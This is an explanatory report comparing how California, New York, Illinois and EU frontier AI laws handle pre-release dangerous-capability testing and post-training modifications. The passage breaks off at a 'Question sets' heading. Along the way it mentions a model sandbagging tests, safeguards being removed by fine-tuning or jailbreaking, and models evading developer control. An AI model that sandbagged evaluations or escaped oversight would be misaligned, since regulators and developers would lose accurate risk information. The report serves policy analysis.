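# Pre-deployment safety testing for dangerous capabilities under frontier AI laws, including unsafe post-training modifications

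## Which models do frontier AI laws cover, and what counts as modifying one?

Frontier AI laws place safety duties on the companies that develop the most powerful general-purpose AI models. California, New York and Illinois have such laws, and the European Union's AI Act contains similar rules. They respond to the risk of mass harm, such as from a model that helps someone build a biological weapon or carries out a large cyberattack. The biggest developers must assess this risk and report on the assessment.

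Much of the assessment consists of tests on the model before release, and the results may not hold once other people modify it. A company can test a model in March and release it in April, and by May others may have trained it further, connected it to new software or removed its protections.

### Models, weights and compute

These laws concern foundation models. *California SB 53* (2025), the state's current frontier AI law, defines a foundation model as one that is trained on broad data, produces general output and can be adapted to many different tasks. This includes the model behind a chatbot that writes code, translates letters and answers chemistry questions, but not a chess program. The EU uses the term "general-purpose AI model" for much the same idea.

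A model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Developers train it by running huge amounts of text and other data through it and gradually adjusting the weights to improve the outputs. Anyone with the file of trained weights can run, copy or change the model. Some developers publish this file, making the model "open-weight", while others keep it on their own servers and sell access.

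Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The American laws set their threshold at 10^26 operations. A machine performing a billion billion operations every second would take a little over three years to do that many, so developers spread the work over large numbers of chips.

Fine-tuning adjusts the weights of an already trained model by training it on additional data. Developers fine-tune a raw model to make it a usable assistant, and their customers fine-tune that assistant for particular jobs.

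Safeguards are measures that stop a model from giving harmful help. Some, such as trained refusals of certain requests, are in the model's weights, while filters that check inputs and outputs are separate software. Someone who downloads an open-weight model therefore gets the refusals but can run the model without the filters.

### Which models fall under each law

California's first attempt at a frontier AI law, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), was a bill that never became law. It would have applied to "covered models", defined as those trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, based on average cloud-computing prices. Fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would also have created a new covered model. From 2027, a state agency was to set the compute thresholds.

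An earlier draft, from March 2024, also covered models that could reasonably be expected to match the performance of a 10^26 model on common benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024). The later text has no such clause.

SB 53 keeps the 10^26 threshold but drops the cost test. It calls a foundation model above the threshold a "frontier model". The operation count includes any later fine-tuning or other material modification by the developer. If a company starts with a foundation model trained using 8 × 10^25 operations and uses another 3 × 10^25 to train it further, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the company has a frontier model.

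Under SB 53, a developer's duties depend on its size. Any developer of a frontier model must publish a short transparency report. A "large frontier developer", which together with its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, must also publish a frontier AI framework explaining how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. An earlier version of the bill set the threshold at $100 million, and lawmakers raised it to answer the bill's opponents, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53* (2025). The drawback is that a start-up with one extremely capable model and little revenue has only the lighter duties. The legislature seems to have known this, since it acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that more legislation may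 then be necessary.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* applies the same compute and revenue thresholds to models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York. Illinois lawmakers based their act in significant part on the other two states' laws, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

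The EU rule, by contrast, applies its strictest duties to general-purpose models "with systemic risk". Under *Article 51* of the AI Act (official European Commission text as of 27 July 2026), a model falls in this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Commission may also designate a model whose capabilities or impact are equivalent. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 operations.

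According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider (the AI Act's word for the company that puts a model on the market) must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold or of learning that it will. The provider may contest the presumption at the same time by arguing that the model does not belong in the class. If the Commission disagrees, the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold.

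The EU's compute threshold of 10^25 operations is a tenth of California's 10^26. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations is therefore presumed to be a systemic-risk model in the EU but is not a frontier model in California. The EU can also designate a model below its threshold as a systemic-risk model, whereas SB 53 covers no model below 10^26, however capable it is.

SB 53's criteria for future revisions of its definitions partly explain why laws use compute as a threshold even though the concern is what a model can do. Developers should be able to determine before training whether the law will apply to them, the check should be simple, and outsiders should be able to verify it. Compute does well on all three criteria, but it measures what goes into a model, and its relation to the model's capabilities keeps changing. The European Commission's *Recital 111*, part of the AI Act's explanatory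 preamble, cites better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to adjust the threshold over time. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations, so increasingly capable models fall below a fixed threshold. More efficient hardware makes computing cheaper, so a growing number of ordinary models exceed it.

The EU already faces the second problem. When the European Commission estimated that a 10^25 training run cost tens of millions of euros, only a handful of companies were developing systemic-risk models. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) predicted that tens of models would pass the threshold within months. It also reported that the Commission had not committed to an update, despite calls from experts and EU governments. The July 2026 text still uses the 10^25 threshold.

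### What counts as mass harm

SB 1047 used the term "critical harm", and SB 53 uses "catastrophic risk", which New York defines the same way as California. In the EU, the details are in the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which independent experts drafted for the Commission. Its safety chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, specifies four systemic risks that every signatory must examine.

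| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Mass casualties or, except for weapons, at least $500 million in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident | No fixed number |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Creating or using one, with mass casualties | Expert-level help in creating or releasing one | Enabling attacks or accidents |
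| Cyberattacks | Attacks on critical infrastructure that a model conducts or gives precise instructions for | Attacks by a model with no meaningful human oversight | Enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks |
| Models acting on their own | Harmful conduct with limited human oversight that would be a crime if a person did it | Murder, assault, extortion or theft with no meaningful human oversight; evading the control of the developer or user | People losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model |
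| Manipulation | Not listed | Not listed | Strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers |

SB 1047 also had a catch-all for other grave harms of comparable severity. The Code likewise requires providers to consider risks beyond the four it specifies, such as those to public health or fundamental rights.

The row on cyberattacks doesn't show that the rules differ on whether they cover a model that only assists a human attacker. For example, a criminal gang might ask a model for instructions at each step of an attack on a power grid. SB 1047 covered that case, and so does the Code, which treats lowering the barriers for malicious actors as part of the risk. On a plain reading, SB 53 does not, because it requires the model itself to carry out the attack with no meaningful human oversight. SB 53 does, however, cover a model that gives a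 human expert-level assistance with biological weapons.

Both Californian texts also exclude harm from information that people could get elsewhere. SB 1047 excluded information that an ordinary person could reasonably find in other public sources. SB 53 excludes information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source "other than a foundation model", so a developer cannot rely on the information being available from a rival's model. Tests therefore need to measure uplift, which is how much better people perform a harmful task with the model than with the other resources they have. Showing that a model can recite dangerous facts is not enough. A dangerous capability is an ability that could materially help cause harm on this scale.

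### The four kinds of post-training modification

SB 1047 has the fullest legal definition of what can happen to a model after training. The State of California defined post-training modification there as "modifying the capabilities of a covered model" or of its derivatives "by any means", and listed four examples:

- Fine-tuning. A museum trains a model on its old catalogue entries so that new ones come out in the house style.
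- Giving the model access to tools or data. A library connects a model to its lending records, so that it can tell readers which books are on the shelf.
- Removing safeguards against hazardous misuse or misbehaviour. A pet-poisoning helpline arranges to have a filter on questions about toxins switched off, because its staff need to know which garden plants are dangerous to dogs.
- Combining the model with other software. A travel company builds a model into its booking site to summarise hotel reviews.

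The list is open-ended, and none of the modifications on it is bad in itself. The bill uses the word "unsafe" elsewhere, in a duty to protect models against "unsafe post-training modifications", but its definitions don't include the word. In practice, one would have had to interpret it using the definition of critical harm, so that a modification is unsafe if the modified model poses an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling such harm.

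The bill linked modified versions to the original model through the term "covered model derivative", which included unmodified copies, many modified copies and copies combined with other software. Harm from a derivative counted as critical harm. The March 2024 draft was more explicit about modification. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, it treated a model as having a "hazardous capability" even if the capability would appear only after outside experts had fine-tuned or otherwise modified the model.

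SB 53 does not define post-training modification. A developer's own later training counts towards the compute total. A "substantially modified version" of a frontier model needs a new transparency report, but large developers describe in their own frameworks how they decide when a modification is substantial. Modification by outsiders appears mainly in the definition of "deploy", which includes making a model available to third parties "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software".

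The Code (Samwald et al.) covers roughly the same ground as SB 1047 by using the word "model" broadly. One model can have many versions, with different fine-tuning, tools or safeguards. For risk assessment, "model" generally means all the versions that together make up the risk, including the most advanced ones with few or no safeguards. Providers should also consider other software that the model might foreseeably be integrated into. The Code applies to the provider's own assessment. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if the change uses more than a third of the original training compute.

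### Lost safeguards and new abilities

SB 1047's definition combines two effects that have different implications for test design. First, a modification can remove safeguards from an ability the model already has. The helpline's model already had information about toxic plants, and switching off the filter changed only what information it gave people. A developer can look for this effect before release by testing a helpful-only model, an internal version without trained refusals.

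A modification can also add ability. A model that reads Old Norse badly may read it well after fine-tuning on enough translated sagas, and a model cannot report which books are on a library's shelves until someone connects it to the lending records. Testing the original model with its refusals removed would reveal neither improvement. The developer can assess added ability only by making the modification or a similar one, or by estimating what other people could achieve.

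Of the four kinds of modification, fine-tuning can have either of these two effects or both at once, because the same extra training may weaken a model's refusals and teach it something new. When a fine-tuned model gives an answer that the original withheld, the answer alone is not enough to tell which of the two happened.

### The laws in order of date

- 2024: California's legislature passes SB 1047, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoes it. Newsom then convenes an expert working group, whose final report of June 2025 becomes the basis for SB 53.
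- 10 July 2025: the EU's Code of Practice appears, as the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) records. Signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, while xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models begin to apply on 2 August.
- 29 September 2025: SB 53 becomes law in California.
- 27 March 2026: Governor Kathy Hochul signs an amended RAISE Act in New York, replacing a version from December 2025. The law firm Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the result as closely tracking California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to another firm, Davis Polk.
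- 6 July 2026: Governor JB Pritzker signs the Illinois act, also effective from 1 January 2027. It is the first of the three state laws to require a yearly independent audit, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, point out.
- 2 August 2026: the Commission gains its enforcement powers over providers of general-purpose models. It can demand information and access to a model for evaluation, require measures to reduce risk, and restrict or recall a model, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Fines can reach 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports. Providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

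## What testing does each law require before a model is released?

California, New York and Illinois require the largest developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risk and summarise what they found, but let each developer choose its own testing methods. SB 1047 would have required testing in California. The EU's AI Act does require it, and the Code of Practice describes what adequate testing involves, including how to allow for later modification.

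| Law | Does it require testing? | Must the developer consider modification by others? | What must the developer publish? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Yes: a written testing procedure and an assessment before release | Yes | Its safety protocol and a yearly audit report, both with redactions |
| SB 53 (California) | No, only disclosure of its own methods and results | No mention in the assessment duties | Its framework, plus summaries of its risk assessments and their results |
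| RAISE Act (New York) | No, only disclosure | No mention in the assessment duties | The same as in California, but with the framework "in detail" |
| Illinois act | No, only disclosure | No mention in the assessment duties | The same as in California, but with machine-readable summaries and a redacted audit report |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Yes, including adversarial testing | No explicit mention | Nothing under this article |
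| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Yes, to a state-of-the-art standard | Yes | Summaries of its framework and model report, where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk |

### SB 1047's duty to test

California's SB 1047 required a developer to write a safety and security protocol before training a covered model. The protocol had to describe how the developer would manage the model's risks and identify a testing procedure. Before releasing the model, or using it for anything besides training and evaluation, the developer had to assess whether it was "reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm".

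The bill required developers to take reasonable care, in their testing procedures, to evaluate whether a model or its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It did not specify any tests or passing scores. Courts apply a standard like "reasonable care" by asking what a careful developer would have done in the same position. The bill listed some relevant factors: the quality of the protocol, whether the developer had followed it, how it compared with the protocols for similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. A developer that tested far less than its rivals would have had trouble defending itself, though the comparison would have been less useful if the whole industry tested poorly.

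The protocol also had to describe in detail how the testing procedure assessed the risks of post-training modifications. For example, the developer of an open-weight model that refuses to help with biological weapons would have had to explain how its tests accounted for someone removing the refusals by fine-tuning. Another provision required the developer to explain how its tests addressed the possibility that the model could be used to modify other models or create new ones. A model that is good at programming might help its user strip the safeguards from a different model or train a new, dangerous one.

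These provisions covered more modifications than the bill's definition of a derivative did. Read literally, the definition included a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, so a copy fine-tuned for $50,000 would not have counted. The duty to describe how the tests assessed post-training modifications had no minimum cost, so a developer could not have left cheap fine-tuning out of its test design.

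The bill would also have required the developer to record the specific tests and results in "sufficient detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure", and to keep those records for as long as the model was available and five years after that. A score alone would not have been enough, since anyone repeating a test needs to know the tasks, the scoring and the version of the model. Outsiders would have had no general right to see these records, but a yearly auditor could have seen unredacted material, and the Attorney General could have asked for the full protocol. Within 30 days of a model's first release, the developer would also have had to send the Attorney General a statement describing the testing behind it, signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior.

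Finally, the test results could rule out a release, because a developer could not release a model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative would cause or materially enable critical harm.

Governor Newsom vetoed the bill over concerns that it was too broad and not appropriately risk-based, according to *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025) by CCIA, a trade association for technology companies. State lawmakers then shifted their focus from liability to transparency, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the think tank CSIS covering the period to June 2026, similarly concludes that the most demanding state proposals failed, while modest ones that mirror what companies already do became law.

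### California requires disclosure

SB 53 leaves the choice of tests to the developer. Its text, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws, requires a large frontier developer to write, follow and publish a framework that covers ten topics. Several of them bear on testing. The developer must describe how it approaches:

- defining and assessing the thresholds it uses to identify capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk
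- applying safeguards in response to what it finds
- reviewing its assessments and safeguards when it decides whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company
- using third parties to assess the risks and the safeguards.

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous capability, set in advance, at which the developer commits to strengthen safeguards or withhold release. One company might set its threshold where a model could guide a person with a biology degree through making a weapon. Another might set it where a model could guide someone with no training, which would let that company release more capable models before the commitment applied. SB 53 allows either threshold and does not specify what evidence would show that a model has crossed it.

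When a large developer deploys a new model, it must publish a transparency report summarizing its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, the involvement of outside evaluators and the other steps it took under its framework. It can put all this in its system card, the report that developers usually publish with a model. A smaller frontier developer has to give only basic facts, such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and contact details, none of which concern the model's dangerous capabilities.

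SB 53 doesn't require an assessment to include a test. A developer could instead rely on expert judgement, or argue that its new model is no more capable than the last one. The developer doesn't have to keep records that would let anyone repeat a test, and the law sets no minimum length or level of detail for the summaries. It also doesn't forbid releasing a model when the results are bad.

The law has some force because a company must comply with the framework it publishes. If a company promises in its framework to run a particular biological test before every release, it breaks the law by skipping the test. But the law can enforce only what the company chose to promise. A promise to "run these four tests on a version without refusals" is easy to check, but a cautious lawyer may well prefer a promise to "conduct appropriate evaluations," which is harder to check. The company can also change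 its framework, and if the change is material, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

A developer must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its compliance with the framework, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. The developer may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must keep the full version for five years. It must also describe the kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit.

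The legislature found that the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public. It wanted more transparency and acknowledged that collective safety would depend partly on developers "taking due care". SB 53 leaves out the general duty of care that SB 1047 would have created.

### Whether SB 53 covers modification by outsiders

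SB 53 doesn't require developers to assess what a model could do after other people modify it. The framework must cover how the developer protects weights from unauthorised modification, but this applies only to unreleased weights. The provision on "substantially modified" models concerns new versions that the developer itself deploys.

The duty is still arguably implicit. Catastrophic risk includes risk from deploying a model, and deployment under SB 53 includes letting others modify the model. A fine-tuned copy also remains a frontier model, because fine-tuning doesn't reduce the computing power used to train the original. On this reading, a developer that publishes its model's weights cannot properly assess catastrophic risk if it ignores easily foreseeable fine-tuning.

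That seems a fair reading of the definitions, but it is hard to derive a duty to test from it. The developer's own framework determines how it conducts the assessment. If the framework covers only the version the company releases, a summary of tests on that version appears to satisfy the reporting duty.

### New York and Illinois add little on testing

California, New York and Illinois now use the same core template, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The Carnegie Endowment notes that New York's original RAISE Act would have barred some releases. Before it was amended, the act also differed from California's law in its definitions, obligations and penalties, according to *The new frontier* by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Some differences remain, and Gluck (2026) compares the two laws in *Comparison of California’s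 SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*.

The amended text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeats California's list of framework topics and its rules for transparency reports almost word for word. It adds no duty to test or to consider modification by outsiders. The main difference is that a New York framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each topic, while California's must describe how the developer "approaches" it. A single sentence on how a company sets its thresholds might therefore satisfy California's law but not New York's.

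Under New York's law, a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can make regulations to implement the act, and may consider additional reporting or publication requirements that serve safety and transparency. The office could probably ask developers to publish more about their tests, but it is less clear that it could order them to run a test, because the act mentions only reporting and publication. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement with the office, but this covers matters such as ownership, addresses and contact people.

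The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the version that passed its first chamber, makes one small addition on test results. Large developers must provide their summaries in a machine-readable format to make claims about models easier to verify. A researcher could automatically collect every developer's summaries, but comparing them would still be difficult because the act requires no common test or scale, and a summary need not contain any numbers.

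The yearly audit in Illinois checks whether the developer has complied with the act's framework and reporting rules. If a framework promises few tests, an auditor can confirm that the company ran them.

Some duties under the Illinois act, including the audit, begin a year after it takes effect, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The framework duty is also delayed. During 2027, a large developer must therefore summarise the assessments it made under a framework that Illinois doesn't yet require. This should matter little in practice, since the same companies need a framework for California.

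### What Article 55 requires in the EU

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate their models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and their physical infrastructure against cyberattacks. The evaluation must use standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, and it must include adversarial testing, in which testers try to get around a model's safeguards or make it do something harmful.

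Article 55 requires providers to test their models, but it doesn't list specific tests, set capability thresholds, or mention fine-tuning or modification by outsiders. The Code of Practice supplies the detail. Providers may also comply in other ways, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains, but a company that refuses to sign the Code must still meet Article 55.

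According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, regulators will assume that a provider that adheres to the Code complies with the Act, which means less paperwork and more legal certainty. But the Code's opening states that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance", so a signatory that ran poor tests could not rely on its signature alone.

### How the Code organises an assessment

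The Code, by Samwald and colleagues, requires a provider to complete a full risk assessment before it puts a model on the EU market. The provider must identify the systemic risks, analyse each one and decide whether the risks are acceptable. If they are not, it must add safeguards or security measures and assess the risks again before proceeding.

Most of the testing takes place during the analysis, which Measures 3.1 to 3.5 divide into five kinds of work. Take the risk of large cyberattacks:

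- **Measure 3.1, background information.** The provider studies sources that don't depend on its own model, such as records of past attacks, research papers, expert interviews and the abilities of rival models.
- **Measure 3.2, model evaluations.** The provider tests the model itself. The Code gives examples that range from question sets to studies of how much the model helps people with a task, and leaves the choice to the provider. Some of the testing must be open-ended, so that testers have a chance of finding abilities they weren't looking for.
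- **Measure 3.3, risk modelling.** The provider traces how the model could lead to harm, for example from an inexperienced criminal with a chatbot to a hospital that loses its computer network.
- **Measure 3.4, risk estimation.** The provider estimates how likely the harm is and how severe it would be. It may use numbers or a rating such as "moderate".
- **Measure 3.5, monitoring.** The provider keeps gathering information once the model is on the market, including by giving independent evaluators access to it.

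The Code requires evaluations to be "at least state-of-the-art", which its glossary defines as going beyond best practice. A provider therefore can't justify weak tests by showing that its competitors run the same ones. California regulators would have difficulty objecting to such tests, because SB 53 only requires a developer to describe how it incorporates standards and industry best practices.

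Appendix 3.1 sets three scientific requirements for evaluations. An evaluation must have internal validity, meaning that its result is accurate under the test conditions. It would fail this requirement if the model had seen the answers during training, and might fail if it had too few questions. An evaluation must also have external validity, meaning that its result is a reasonable guide to behaviour outside the test. Finally, it must be reproducible, so that other researchers can get consistent results from the same data, code and conditions. SB 1047's rule on replicable records had a similar purpose.

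The Code also covers testers' working conditions. Testers need enough computing power, staff, information and time, as well as access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most risks and methods. Testers should also have engineering help to find software bugs or refusals that make the model look less capable than it is. These conditions matter most when a company is rushing to release a model, and none of the state laws has comparable provisions.

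To decide whether a risk is acceptable, the provider compares the results with risk tiers, which work much like capability thresholds. The tiers must be measurable and defined in terms of the model's capabilities, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. Providers choose where each tier begins, as developers do in California. Unlike those developers, a signatory may release a model only if it determines that the risks are acceptable.

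### Where fine-tuning enters the tests

Appendix 3.2 covers elicitation, which means drawing out the most a model can do. A model may fail a task it can do if testers use a poor prompt or give it too little time. Providers must minimise the risk of this under-elicitation, and the risk that the model deceives them, for example by sandbagging (performing below its real ability on a test).

The appendix gives several examples of how to do this. Testers can let the model use more computing power while it works on an answer (test-time compute), relax limits on how often it may act, give it tools, write better prompts, or fine-tune it. They can also build scaffolding, the surrounding software that lets a model plan, act and try again. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares these examples with what eight developers reported about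 their tests. Anthropic, for instance, reported adapting test-time compute for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in its tests on cyberattacks and on weapons. In some of the results, a task counted as a success if any of five attempts worked.

Fine-tuning is only an example in this list, so the appendix doesn't require every provider to fine-tune its model for every test. A stronger requirement a few lines later is that the provider's elicitation must at least match what the relevant misusers could achieve in the provider's risk scenarios. If those scenarios include people who can fine-tune the model, testing with prompts alone will fall short unless the provider has another way to match what they could achieve.

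How demanding this is depends on how the model is released. Anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model, so it would be hard to write a realistic scenario that leaves fine-tuning out. If the model stays on the company's servers and customers can't fine-tune it, an outsider would first have to steal the weights. The Code doesn't specify the attacker's budget, skill or amount of data for these tests, so two providers could assume quite different attackers and reach different conclusions about similar models.

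The provider must also test the model under the conditions in which it expects people to use it. For example, if the provider plans to build the model into a programming tool that can run code, the evaluations should give the model equivalent software and tools. The same applies to uses the provider knows of for similar models, unless it can rule them out for its own model.

If a provider's case for release depends on safeguards, Appendix 3.3 requires it to test how well they withstand attacks such as fine-tuning and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions). The more the case depends on a safeguard, the broader and deeper the testing must be. The provider should also consider whether people have already got around the safeguard and how likely it is to become less effective.

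The two appendices cover both effects of modification. Attacking the safeguards shows how easily someone could remove them, while elicitation shows what the model could do without them, perhaps with some extra training and better tools. A provider that only attacked the safeguards might learn that the model's refusals are easy to remove, but not whether the model could do anything dangerous without them.

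The Code also requires providers to include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must account for the possibility that the tests didn't draw out the model's full capabilities, that those capabilities will improve after the assessment, or that people will circumvent the safeguards. The Code gives no figure, so each provider has to choose a suitable margin and justify it.

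### What EU regulators see and what the public sees

A signatory sends its results to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, in a Safety and Security Model Report. The report must include all evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks, and explain how the provider ran and scored each test and elicited the model's capabilities. It must also include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, which lets the regulator read what the model wrote instead of relying on a summary score.

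In the report, the provider must also compare the model's risks with safeguards in place to its risks when its capabilities are fully elicited. The AI Office can see from a large gap that the provider is relying heavily on safeguards. The provider must also set out the foreseeable conditions under which its justification for release would no longer hold.

The public gets much less, because a signatory publishes summaries of its framework and report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks, and it may remove sensitive information. In California, a large developer must publish its framework and summaries of its results for every new frontier model, but it doesn't have to send the state a detailed report on the tests before release. European regulators may therefore see far more than Californian ones, but the public may learn more from the documents California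 requires.

### The exemption for "similarly safe or safer" models

Companies often release a smaller or cheaper version of a model they have already assessed, and repeating the full assessment may reveal little new. Appendix 2 of the Code allows less demanding requirements if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a safe reference model.

A reference model must either have completed the Code's full assessment, with acceptable results and a report to the AI Office, or have been on the market before the Code was published. In either case, the provider must understand well how the model works and what it can do, and have no other reasonable grounds to believe its risks are unacceptable. Because of the date rule, providers do not have to reassess their older models, but a reference model may never have undergone the tests the Code now requires.

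The new model then has to meet three conditions for the risk in question:

- The provider foresees no materially different way in which the harm could happen.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or minor gains that don't materially increase the risk.
- The provider knows of no difference between the models, for example in their design, tools or safeguards, that it could reasonably expect to increase the risk materially.

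The exemption excuses the provider from bringing in outside evaluators for that risk. If the model qualifies for every risk the provider has identified, the provider also doesn't need to make routine six-monthly updates to its report. For a model that qualifies, the provider doesn't need to publish a summary of the report. The provider must still evaluate the model, although the Code lets it reuse earlier work that is still appropriate.

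Modification makes the benchmark condition less reassuring. The Code usually treats all versions of a model together, but these comparisons involve a single version of each model. Two versions with equal scores may respond differently to fine-tuning, and a lightweight benchmark wouldn't reveal the difference. The other conditions offer some protection. If the reference model is available only through the company's servers and the new one is open-weight, outsiders can alter the new model's weights directly. That creates a new route to harm, so the provider would struggle to call the models similarly safe even with identical scores.

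### One release under different rules

Suppose a large developer wants to publish the weights of a new model. It has tested only the version trained to refuse dangerous requests, which declined nearly all of them and scored well below the developer's threshold.

In California, testing only the released version of a model may be enough. If the company's framework promises no other tests, the company has kept its promise and can publish a summary and release the model. But a statement that the model cannot help anyone build a weapon might be materially misleading if the company knows that a little fine-tuning would remove the model's refusals. The same would be true in New York and Illinois.

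A signatory of the EU Code would need to do more testing, because refusals show little about what the model can do, and the provider's tests haven't matched the abilities of people who would download the weights and fine-tune them. The provider also hasn't tested its safeguards under attack. SB 1047 would also have exposed the gap by requiring the developer to explain in its protocol how these tests assessed post-training modifications.

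### Penalties

The laws' penalties differ in size and in what triggers them. Under SB 1047, the Attorney General could have sought up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and up to 30% for later ones. For a model that took $200 million of computing power to train, the maximums would have been $20 million and $60 million. These penalties would have applied only if the violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. Poor test records alone would not have led to a penalty, but the Attorney General could have asked a court to order the developer to comply.

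SB 53 allows penalties even without such harm. A large developer that fails to publish a required document, makes a prohibited misleading statement or breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The maximum is about 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company in this class, which earns just over $500 million. New York and Illinois set the same limit for a first violation and raise it to $3 million for later ones. Illinois also penalises a missing audit.

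In all three states, only the Attorney General can seek these penalties, and only against large developers. A smaller frontier developer has to publish a transparency report, but it doesn't face these penalties if it fails to.

The EU can fine a provider up to 3% of its global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a provider with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. The €15 million maximum applies only to providers with a turnover below €500 million. The fine is for breaching the AI Act, so a provider that hasn't signed the Code can still be fined for failing to evaluate its model adequately.

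## What do developers test for, and what does a test consist of?

Frontier developers mainly test for three dangers: help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that escape human control. They can't test for a catastrophe itself, so they test for the abilities needed to cause one.

### From a scenario to a release decision

Suppose a gang wants to shut down a city's water supply and demand a ransom. A developer might deal with this risk in six steps:

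1. It describes the scenario. The gang has ordinary programming skills and uses the model to break into the water company's control system.
2. It works out what ability the model would need. Here, the model would have to find a flaw in well-defended software and turn it into a working attack.
3. It sets a capability threshold for that ability.
4. It tests the model, for example by giving it flawed software on an isolated computer and counting how often it breaks in.
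5. It judges whether the model has reached the threshold, using the scores and any other evidence.
6. It decides what to do. It might release the model to everyone, add filters, limit access to vetted customers, or hold the model back.

Google calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. In its report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google explains that it analyses the main foreseeable paths from a model to severe harm, then defines each level as the minimum set of capabilities a model would need to cause that harm. The levels cover weapons, cybersecurity, machine-learning research and harmful manipulation. Google also has an exploratory approach to misalignment, where a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend.

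Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, is a useful case to follow from tests to release. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. Fable has strict filters and is open to everyone, while Mythos has looser ones and is for vetted users. Anthropic assessed the model against these thresholds:

| Domain | Threshold | What the model would have to do |
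|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | CB-1 | Significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a known type of weapon and use it |
| Chemical and biological weapons | CB-2 | Replace the rare experts whom a well-resourced team would need to develop a novel weapon |
| Cyberattacks | Tier 1 | Give meaningful technical help with known attack methods, while still depending on people to complete large operations |
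| Cyberattacks | Tier 2 | Carry out whole operations on its own, including new attack methods |
| Automated AI research | One threshold | Replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or dramatically speed up AI progress |

For many of its tests, Anthropic sets a benchmark for interpreting the scores, such as the average result of human experts. These benchmarks are separate from the thresholds, none of which is a test score. A model can beat several benchmarks without Anthropic concluding that it has crossed a threshold.

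Companies also revise their thresholds, so the same label can mean slightly different things in two system cards. For example, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists updates to the thresholds for automated AI research and novel weapons.

### Biological and chemical weapons

Developers use more types of test for biology than for any other domain because they can't ethically run a direct test of whether a novice with a chatbot could build a biological weapon. Each type of test covers part of that question.

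#### Question sets

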